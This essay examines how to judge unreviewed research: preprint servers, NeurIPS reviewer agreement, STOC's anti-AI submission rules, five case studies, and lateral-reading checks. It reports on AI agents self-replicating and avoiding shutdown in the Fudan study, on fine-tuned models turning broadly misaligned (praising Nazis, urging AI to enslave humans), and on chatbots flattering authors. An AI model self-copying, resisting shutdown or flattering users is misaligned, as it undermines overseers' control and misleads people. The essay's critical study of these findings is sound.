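Turning a blog post into an arXiv paper isn't always easy. One researcher submitted a PDF export of a well-regarded analysis of how a small neural network learns arithmetic, and arXiv rejected it as a blog post. arXiv then rejected a properly typeset version. Converting another post took 89 hours. Some of that time went on margins and diagrams, and some on further explanation and citations, which those involved thought had improved the work.

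Other members want authors to go further and submit to journals and conferences. They argue that outside experts can often tell quickly that an idea is old or unworkable, and that people write more clearly when they expect a sceptical stranger to read the result. One academic suggested, while admitting it was cynical, that authors who don't publish also protect themselves from competition, because newcomers have to come to them to learn about the work. Others found this implausible, since anyone can read a forum post for free. They thought people skip journals because formatting and revising take time away from research, which is the reason people usually give.

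Defenders of the forums also say that comments are a better form of review. Comments arrive within days, everybody can read them, and the author can reply, whereas many journals keep their reviewers' reports private. Fast public criticism can work very well. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a 2023 preprint that announced a room-temperature superconductor. Other laboratories tried to replicate the result, and within a couple of weeks their preprints seemed to have debunked it.

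But a room-temperature superconductor would have been a huge discovery, so many people had a reason to check. According to the same article, the vast majority of preprints probably get no meaningful vetting. A post about a new way to test chatbots might attract a dozen comments on its implications and none from anyone who ran the code. Commenters choose what interests them, while an editor has to find reviewers for dull papers too. Readers of a forum post can at least see which kind of comments it got.

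### When a repository link counts against a paper

LessWrong's moderators explain in a notice to some rejected authors that when new users submit little more than links to papers on open repositories, this has usually indicated "crackpot-esque material, or AI-generated speculation".

A marker's likelihood ratio depends on who is using it, so the moderators can reasonably be wary of links from newcomers even though the site's members urge one another to use arXiv. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of newcomers with sound ideas submit mostly links, as do 30 per cent of newcomers with unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is then one-sixth, and submitting mostly links lowers the chance that a newcomer's work is sound from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. Among established researchers, the same kind of link might make no difference. The notice describes the moderators' experience but gives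 no count.

The rule is hard on an outsider who has done good work but posted it on Zenodo because they knew nobody who could endorse them for arXiv.

Many newcomers believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot's help. Advice on LessWrong is to start by showing the idea to a different model, from a new account with no memory of earlier conversations. The prompt shouldn't reveal whose idea it is, because chatbots tend to flatter authors. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer, and shouldn't take a bad one back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The author should then publish a specific prediction and run an experiment that could prove it wrong, before writing a short write-up, linking to the data and asking for comments.

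Some members doubt this advice, arguing that chatbots are unreliable judges of obscure subjects and that plenty of good science consists of observation or theory with no new experiment. Defenders of the advice reply that people who have fooled themselves would seize on any exception. One reader recognised their own project in the description and felt crushed. They had written to experts and heard nothing back, so they decided to prepare the work for peer review, reasoning that reviewers would have to honestly try to evaluate it. For an unknown researcher, that obligation may be the main advantage of peer review over a comment section.

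### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Each time, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review them. In the 2021 experiment, the committees didn't know which papers were being reviewed twice.

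| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two completed reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The 580 papers in the last column include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

The committees did better than chance, but one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They rarely agreed on the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. So an "oral" or "spotlight" label adds little to the fact that NeurIPS accepted the paper. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, and one set of committees flagged 23 and the other 22, again with three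 in common.

Part of the disagreement is less serious because many papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the borderline cases as agreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent.

A rough model turns the 2021 results into a likelihood ratio. Suppose that a fifth of the submissions deserved acceptance and that the two committees judged each paper independently. To produce the figures in the table, each committee would have to accept about 72 per cent of the deserving papers and 10 per cent of the others, which gives acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 7. Acceptance is therefore much better evidence than a DOI, even though a second committee would replace half of the accepted papers. Rejection is less informative than authors may fear, because each committee would also reject 28 per cent of the deserving papers.

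"Deserving" in this model means only whatever the committees tend to agree on. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but still choose badly.

ICLR's organisers say that reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to verify, and its significance, which is entirely subjective. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that its two committees disagreed mainly about significance. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four of the 203 disputed papers for fatal flaws, and accepted two more after the committees argued over their flaws. The experiment can't show whether fatal flaws were rare or both committees missed most of them.

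Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also counted citations to the 2014 papers. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure attention more than soundness, and the accepted papers all scored fairly well, so a correlation among them would be harder to detect. Still, a reader outside the field mostly wants to know whether somebody would have stopped a bad paper, and cares less about which good paper is best.

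Both experiments took place before language models could write a convincing paper or a convincing review, so the figures may be different now.

### What review changes in a paper

Comparing a preprint with its published version is another way to see what reviewers contribute. Sever found, mainly from evidence in biomedicine, that the two typically differ only slightly. This may be because most preprints are already sound or because reviewers don't change much. The audit by Zhao and colleagues supports the second explanation for reference lists, since most of the hallucinated references in their bioRxiv sample remained in the journal version.

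These comparisons miss some of what review does. They leave out papers that no journal accepted, and they can't detect improvements that authors made before posting because they expected review. ICLR's organisers list these early improvements among their reasons for having peer review. Another reason is to communicate credibility to people who can't assess the research but have to make policy or business decisions that depend on it. ICLR wants outsiders to give its decisions some weight, whereas Crossref doesn't want them to treat DOIs that way.

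Review would probably add less to a company's report on its own model. An outside referee can check whether the conclusions follow from the tests, but can't repeat the tests on a model the company hasn't released, or look for test questions in training data it keeps secret.

### STOC makes authors explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to make submissions harder to fake. STOC has little to do with AI safety, but safety conferences face the same problem. AI tools can now solve important open problems for people who don't understand the solution, or even why the problem mattered. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list has 1,665.

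Under STOC's new rules, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public, so reviewers and everyone else can see the authors' names. Authors may use language models but must disclose any substantive use. They must also submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one of them explains the work on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but require a human author to give the talk.

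The video is a signal in Spence's sense because it takes some authors more effort than others. An author who understands a proof can record a simple talk about it in an afternoon, while one who got the proof from a chatbot has to learn it first or risk giving an embarrassing half-hour talk. A chatbot could reduce that effort by teaching them the proof, but STOC wants authors who have learned their proofs properly.

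Because names are public, anyone will be able to work out which papers STOC turned down once it announces its decisions, so a careless submission could also damage its author's reputation. The limit of five is similar to the caps at ICLR and arXiv.

The video shows whether an author understands the paper, but not whether the paper is right, since people can explain a mistaken proof fluently. Reviewers can also reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, so a correct proof may fail if its authors can't explain it. That seems reasonable for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it would be a worse rule for an archive, where a correct result is useful even if its author explains it badly. Outsiders can't use the videos, because STOC shows them only to the committee and reviewers, who don't have to watch them.

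In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow expects the video requirement to add useful friction. He thinks a fake video of an author would be too expensive for now, and a machine-written script would probably be easy to spot. But he worries that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers, and that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose supervisors have many papers.

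Naming authors can also let their reputations influence reviewers, which is an old problem. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* retells a story about Lord Rayleigh, already a famous physicist in 1886, whose name was missing from a paper he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The association rejected the paper, then accepted it at once when it learned who had written it. Anonymous review gives unknown authors some protection from this, but STOC has decided that accountability matters more. Its committee calls all of the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work.

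Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, describes a similar problem in university hiring. Candidates can now produce more papers with less effort, and committees were already too inclined to count them. A group of theory researchers recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing more thoroughly how well the candidate understands those works, for example with a blackboard talk. Fortnow is less hopeful about statements disclosing how authors used AI, because he expects authors to write them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees start judging people by them.

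## Five unreviewed AI claims and what became of them

Most people who come across a claim about AI can't question the researchers, so they have only the paper, its credibility markers and other people's reactions. Each of the five claims below spread before a journal or conference had accepted it. They were chosen because they became well known, so they can't show how often unreviewed AI papers are wrong. It is also hard to tell why people believed them, because readers usually saw the repository, the university's name, the endorsements and the conclusion together.

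### Fudan's self-replication "red line"

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced on arXiv that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two systems ten times each. The one running on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times, and the one running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 nine times. International statements on AI safety often list self-replication among the few "red lines" that AI must not cross. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk of self-replication for stronger models. The researchers warn in their abstract that AIs could "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings", and call for international cooperation to govern them.

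The body of the paper describes something narrower. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and gave it free access to a computer that held its own files. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Anyone can download the two models, so the systems didn't have to steal anything from a company's servers. Pan and colleagues chose downloadable models partly because a copy of a system that uses OpenAI's o1 would still depend on OpenAI.

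The abstract also says that the systems can use self-replication to avoid shutdown. In that test, the researchers played a "bad actor" who had added code telling the system to copy itself when somebody tried to turn it off. The system followed the instruction, but a person had supplied the goal.

Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate well, but one success shows that self-replication is possible, and the basic result is easy to believe. The claim that it crosses the red line is weaker. Pan and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of a critical risk as "self-replication with minimal human instruction", and a one-line command arguably fits that. But an AI that escaped human control would also have to start copying itself unasked and run on computers whose owners hadn't agreed to it, and the experiment tested neither. The comparison with OpenAI and Google is also imperfect, because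 the Fudan researchers had improved the software that helps the model plan.

The group repeated and broadened its claim in March 2025. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), another arXiv preprint, reports that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. Testing more systems makes a fluke less likely, but the study isn't independent confirmation because the same laboratory did the work. It also can't settle whether the laboratory's definition of self-replication is the one that matters.

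arXiv made the paper easy to find and Fudan's name suggested competent authors, but neither is evidence about the red line. The phrase itself may have done more, because it connects a laboratory result to a danger that governments and companies had already named. Nobody can measure these effects separately, since the paper never circulated without all three.

### The materials laboratory that no company recognised

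At about the same time, Toner-Rodgers (2024), a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. The paper described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and 82 per cent of the scientists said they had become less satisfied with their work.

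Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called the paper "fantastic", and *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, according to Futurism. In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart later reported in the *Journal* that the newspaper had photographed Toner-Rodgers between two of his mentors, and that the paper was soon influential enough to be cited in Congress. The paper also reached people who work on AI safety, including the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which used it in an argument that human-level AI could arrive by 2030.

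Acemoglu and another MIT economist, David Autor, eventually grew worried about the research and alerted the university. MIT began a confidential review in early February 2025 and announced on 16 May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). Between those dates, two official bodies relied on the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a report dated 27 March by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, and a European Central Bank publication dated 1 April. Both bodies presumably didn't know that MIT was investigating.

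MIT's conclusion is public, but student privacy law prevents it from publishing what its review found. Journalists have reported some of the evidence. Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* quotes the *Journal*'s report that Toner-Rodgers admitted to other students that he had faked an agreement to use a company's data. He had also apparently registered a web address similar to that of Corning, a materials company, which then won control of it. Corning and another company, 3M, told the *Journal* that they hadn't run the experiment or given him data. The UCLA Faculty Association (2025) reproduced a passage in which the *Journal* concluded that he appeared to have invented the entire study.

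The paper's first page has a footnote with thanks to Acemoglu and Autor for their guidance, a federal grant number and a reference to an approval from MIT's ethics committee. These details would reassure many readers. But the grant comes from a fellowship programme for graduate students, and the approval was for a survey of the scientists. Even if both are genuine, neither shows that anyone had confirmed the experiment took place. The paper didn't name the company, so a sceptical reader couldn't simply contact it to check.

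arXiv can't explain much of the attention. Hardly any of the papers it posts appear in national newspapers. Praise from two famous economists at the author's own university is a far likelier cause. Their endorsement was also better evidence than a place on arXiv, because they knew the subject and the student, but they had not seen the experiment.

The paper's conclusion helped too. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, published on The BS Detector, a materials scientist recalls not opening the preprint when the news stories came out, because it seemed unsurprising that researchers with AI tools would get more done. Dugan and Lahart describe the same finding as surprising and even hopeful. Perhaps the paper appealed to both optimists and pessimists, since it reported more discoveries but also unhappy scientists. The effect of the conclusion can't be separated from that of the endorsements,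 because the economists may have praised the paper for the same findings that attracted journalists.

Peer review hadn't caught the problem by the time MIT acted. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* and, according to The BS Detector, said on his website that the journal had invited him to revise it. MIT confirms the submission but doesn't mention an invitation. If there was one, the journal's reviewers had read the paper and thought it promising. MIT's economists have since discussed checking the raw data behind students' papers, which journal reviewers would often find difficult.

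MIT understood that only an author could ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, so it told Toner-Rodgers to do so. He hadn't by 16 May, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor publicly advised people not to rely on it. They said they spoke up because the paper was influencing discussions of AI and science although it was unpublished. A withdrawal notice on arXiv would warn people who went back to the paper, but not those who had only read about it in a government report.

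### Ransomware and the figure of 80.83 per cent

In April 2025, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and employees of the security company Safe Security released a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It claimed that AI drives 80 per cent of attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper was on the website of an MIT research centre and had a working-paper number on its title page, but no DOI.

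It spread anyway. The centre linked to it in Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59*, and according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, the business school published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive data. Rosenquist (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* that the report was available "for direct download from MIT".

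Siegel and colleagues got the figure by counting 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024 and attributing 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to groups they described as "AI-enabled". They didn't establish that AI had played a part in each attack. Under this method, all of a group's attacks would count even if it had used a chatbot only once, to polish an email.

The eight groups in the paper's main list account for all 2,272 attacks. The last column below describes the source the paper cites beside each group's name.

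| Group | Attacks counted | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page warning that the group was "poised" to use AI in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of detecting an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page about an attack on one victim |
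| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's report on "AI-powered ransomware" |

Gooding (2025) reports in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the government advisories mentions AI. The four groups whose AI use is sourced to those advisories account for 1,707 attacks. Without them, the share of attacks attributed to groups using AI falls from 81 to 20 per cent. That still includes Akira, whose attacks in 2023 and 2024 are counted on the basis of a prediction about 2025. Some of these groups may well have used AI, but the cited sources don't show it.

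A reader with little knowledge of security could also have found smaller problems. The counts for ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta in the paper's text are reversed in its table, and one passage applies the 80.83 per cent figure to 2024 alone. The paper also presents WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both date from 2017, years before ChatGPT.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of these groups, led the criticism in late October. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that companies that respond to attacks still see mostly familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He also objected that Safe Security sold an AI product and that MIT academics, including the lead author, sat on its advisory board, which he said the paper didn't disclose. The title page did show that two authors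 worked for the company. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave its blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Techzine also reports that Google's AI-generated search summary included a statement that there was no evidence for the percentage. This was correct, though it may have come from the critics. The September news stories linked directly to the file on MIT's website, and because the paper had no DOI, MIT had no registered record to mark as withdrawn.

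This is the only one of the five claims that spread without a repository or a DOI. MIT's name seems to have been the main reason it spread, and writers who repeated the figure of 80.83 per cent mentioned MIT prominently. The conclusion also suited an industry that sells protection against new threats. The exact figure probably made the paper look more careful than a rough estimate would have, but there is no version without MIT's name or without the decimals for comparison.

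### A joke reply to Apple

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested AI models on logic puzzles of increasing difficulty. Beyond a certain point, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and the researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning. The paper caused a "sharp divide within the AI community", according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of several papers that re-examined it.

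Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which argued that Apple's tests were at fault, not the models. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, had written most of the text, and the first version on arXiv listed "C. Opus" as an author. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later explained that the paper was a joke full of errors.

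Many people had taken the reply seriously by then. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025) attributed it to Lawsen and "C. Opus" of Anthropic, though it suggested that "C. Opus" might be the AI model. The abstract of another paper, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), soon called it a "compelling critique" by "Opus and Lawsen". In November, a machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers. An Anthropic employee pointed out the mistake, and Shin (2025), who had written up the discussion, added a correction and an apology five months after Lawsen had explained the joke.

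The paper's best-known argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and can produce only a limited number in one answer. Lawsen's paper argued that the models had failed because they reached this limit.

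The original calculation assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after each move. At 10 tokens per move, the total comes to about 5 × (2ᴺ)², which for seven discs is

5 × 128² = 81,920 tokens.

That exceeds a limit of 64,000, so a model with this limit would fail at seven discs, roughly where Apple saw accuracy collapse. But readers pointed out that the models write the list of moves only once. The 127 moves for seven discs then take about 1,270 tokens, and a model wouldn't reach the limit until 13 discs, whereas most models in Apple's tests had failed before nine.

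The error had therefore produced the close match with Apple's results that made the argument persuasive. Lawsen corrected it in a second version, arguing instead that the models choose to stop early. The evidence for this is weaker and consists mainly of one model's remark that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Lawsen also reports that several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 discs, but doesn't say how many trials there were and admits there were too few for firm statistics.

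Another of the paper's arguments was right. Apple had also used a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, and some versions have no solution because the boat holds only three and there are too many people to move under the rules. Apple still gave models a score of zero for not solving them. Since the paper was partly right, it is hard to say how far people were fooled. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, called the paper a joke that included real criticisms of Apple's work, which seems about right.

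An error in the references could have warned readers. The entry for Apple's paper, the work under discussion, gives the arXiv number of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Readers could tell from the number alone that it dated from January 2025, five months before Apple's paper appeared.

arXiv probably mattered more here than for the other claims, because Lawsen had no university post and the paper had no famous endorser. Lawsen could have made the same joke in a blog post, but it would have looked less like research and other papers would have been less likely to cite it. Lawsen said that a researcher in the field had explained why nobody saw the joke, which was that reviewers regularly get conference submissions of about this quality. Anthropic's name also misled some readers, although the company had nothing to do with the paper.

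Many readers also wanted a rebuttal. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accused AI enthusiasts of using an "error-ridden joke" to save face. He had long argued that such models reason poorly, so he had his own reasons to welcome Apple's paper.

The second version doesn't mention that the paper began as a joke. It also omits Claude from the author list, with a footnote explaining that arXiv doesn't allow AI authors. That rule ensures that a person takes responsibility for each paper, but here it also removed the most obvious clue that the paper was unusual.

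### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, AI safety researchers posted a preprint whose result sounded less plausible than the materials study's. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazis, give dangerous advice and assert that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

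Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the trained model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore couldn't explain the change, and the researchers suspected that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code.

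By June 2025, a group with no authors in common with the original paper had produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models from three families. It therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory, model or set of training examples. Some of the other follow-up papers share authors with the original, so they are weaker confirmation.

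Later work has supported the finding and made it more precise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls it robust and finds that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, report that the effect is broad but varies from one question to the next.

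The International Conference on Machine Learning published a reviewed version of the preprint in 2025. The *Nature* article, which appeared in January 2026, is a separate paper, although people often describe it as the published version of the preprint. It summarises the earlier work and adds new experiments. In one, the researchers trained models on number sequences that an "evil" AI had written, full of numbers such as 666, and saw the effect again. In another, the effect appeared in a model that hadn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant, so assistant training can't be the sole cause.

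The article also acknowledges that another AI model judged whether the answers were misaligned, that most follow-up studies used training examples that were at least partly machine-made, and that the questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice. *Nature*'s press release, Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), adds that researchers still need to find out why the effect happens and how to prevent it.

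Review at *Nature* missed a citation error. To support the statement that several follow-up studies replicated the effect, the article cites two papers. One is the team's own original paper, and the other is a 2023 study of how language models reason by analogy, which came out before anybody had reported emergent misalignment. The replications are real, and the article cites them elsewhere, so this looks like a mistake in numbering the references.

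The dates make the influences on this claim easier to separate than those on the others. The first replications appeared months before the *Nature* article, so the journal's prestige can't have prompted them. arXiv helped by making the result public quickly. *Nature* took almost nine months to publish the follow-on article after receiving it in April 2025, and the field would have lost that time if everyone had waited. It is less clear whether the result was welcome. It supported existing worries about AI but also surprised the people who held them, and experts surveyed in advance had not predicted it.

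The team also released its training examples and code, and put a copy of the code on Zenodo, with a DOI, so that other researchers can download and run it.

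## What to check instead

Much of the best evidence about a paper is outside it. Emergent misalignment became believable because other labs found it too, and a reader could learn that from a short search without understanding the experiments. Judging a source by looking up what others say about it is called lateral reading, and researchers have tested how well it works.

### Why leave the page

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate live websites. In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two American medical groups with official-looking websites. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members and published the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians had perhaps 200 to 500 members and had split from the Academy in 2002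 over adoption by same-sex couples.

The researchers gave each conclusion 0 points if it was wrong, 1 if it was vague and 2 if it was specific and correct.

| Group | Average score for the College's site | Average score for the Academy's site |
|---|---|---|
| Fact checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Most students thought the College was the more reliable of the two. Students and historians tended to stay on a site and were often taken in by its logo or domain name. One fact checker left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name and read about the split on Wikipedia. But the study included only ten fact checkers, all professionals, so it can't show that teaching the method would help other people.

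Later trials suggest that they do, at least for a while. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), 271 high-school students whose teachers gave them six one-hour lessons over three months improved more than 228 who had ordinary classes. Education Week (2020), apparently describing the same trial, reported that the researchers had randomly chosen three of six schools to receive the lessons. With so few schools, ordinary differences between them could explain some of the result.

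*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants in total. In the 14 studies of lateral reading, trained groups scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than untrained groups (Hedges' *g*, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 71 per cent of untrained people.

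The other three approaches averaged between 0.35 and 0.42, and their intervals overlap with lateral reading's, so its lead may be partly due to chance. Results varied so much that Fendt and colleagues predict a new study of lateral reading could find anything from a small harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44). When studies measured whether people could tell credible sources from unreliable ones, which is what a reader of a new paper needs to do, the average for all approaches was only 0.29.

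The benefits of training people to check sources may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Learning to check either the outlet or the claim produced small improvements, some too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, all groups had improved, including the control group, and the trained groups were no longer clearly ahead. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) describes a study of 459 Swedish students in which short lessons had no long-term effect. A written list of checks may therefore be more useful than a lesson people have to remember.

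People also need motivation to check. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed British adults social media posts about science and let them search the web before judging whether the claims were valid. In the second experiment, which had 3,003 participants and used mostly unfamiliar sources, 64.6 per cent judged correctly with neither tips nor a bonus. Tips on lateral reading raised this to 66.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Offering to double the small participation fee for a correct answer raised it to 71.2 per cent, and combining the offer with the tips raised it to 72.9 per cent.

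In the first experiment, two posts described the same scientific article in similar words. When the post came from BBC News, 90.7 per cent of participants correctly rated it as valid, compared with 77.3 per cent when it came from the *Daily Mail*. Among people who had seen the tips, 20 per cent followed them when they didn't know the source, but only 6.7 per cent did when they trusted it. This may help explain why the ransomware figure spread so far under MIT's name. Readers are less likely to check a paper from a famous institution, even though it needs the same checks as any other.

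### Checklists and searches that mislead

Librarians have long taught checklists that have readers examine only the source itself. A popular one is the CRAAP test, which covers a source's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, as *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* explains. C&RL News' *Rethinking CRAAP* argues that the academics in Wineburg and McGrew's study went wrong because they focused on studying the site itself. Many of the backdated papers on Zenodo would probably do well on such a test, since they have recent dates, named authors and a scholarly purpose.

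*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, a preprint, compares the two approaches in an experiment with 1,336 people. People who learned to look for warning signs in the text, such as odd formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources believed more of the true news and less of the false.

Reading the paper is still worthwhile for anyone who has time. The bixonimania papers included plain-English statements that they were made up, and simple addition would have exposed mistakes in several other papers described earlier. Reading is a limited check, though, because it is easy to produce a paper with no visible faults.

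Leaving the page to check a claim can also mislead readers. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news stories. Searching online made people more likely to believe the false ones. In one experiment with 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19 per cent more likely to rate a false claim as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. Aslett and colleagues warn of "data voids", topics on which a search finds only low-quality pages that agree with the claim.

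The German trial found no sign that searching backfired, perhaps because its participants had been taught how to search. But new AI safety terms are good candidates for data voids, as bixonimania was. It is safer to search for the title with the authors, the conference or the word "replication". It also helps to look through the whole page of results before clicking any, which Panizza and colleagues call click restraint.

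### Seven checks in order

The first four checks below mainly catch fakes and false descriptions. The last three take longer but give better evidence of whether the findings are right.

1. Click the DOI and compare the title and authors on the landing page with those in the reference. A mismatch may mean that a language model invented the reference. A dead link may just be a typing error, so it's worth searching for the title as well. Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity*, which announces a guide to DOI records, prints the guide's own DOI with a full stop missing.

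2. Read the record type and find a date that the server assigned. The type shows whether the item is, for example, a preprint, a journal article or a dataset. On arXiv, the submission history gives the time of each version, and an earlier version may make a different claim. On Zenodo, the registration date is the one to trust, since it exposed the backdated papers there.

3. Look for a reviewed version on the journal's or conference's own website. The words "accepted at" on a preprint come from its author. Some conferences, including ICLR, handle reviews on a site called OpenReview, where anyone can read what ICLR's reviewers objected to, even for papers they rejected. A place in a workshop attached to a conference usually means lighter review than a place in its main programme.

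4. Confirm that the authors exist and work where the paper says they do. A page on the employer's website is better evidence than a profile the author created, and best of all is one that lists the paper. This check can expose invented authors and borrowed names. It can also reveal that an author works for a company with something to sell.

5. Search for retractions, withdrawals and criticism. Retraction Watch keeps a free database of retracted papers, and critics of AI papers often write on blogs or social media. If a search finds no criticism of a week-old paper, that means very little.

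6. Look for the data, code, prompts and exact model version. AI companies change and retire their models, so a paper that gives only a product's name may be impossible to repeat. Released files don't make a result right, but they let other people find out.

7. Look for a reproduction by people who share no authors, employer or financial interest with the original team. Rerunning the original code can catch mistakes in the reported numbers. A new experiment with different questions or models can also catch a fluke or a badly designed test.

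A reader can stop as soon as one check is decisive. For example, a reader who finds that the listed authors don't exist doesn't need to look for their code.

### What the DOI record adds

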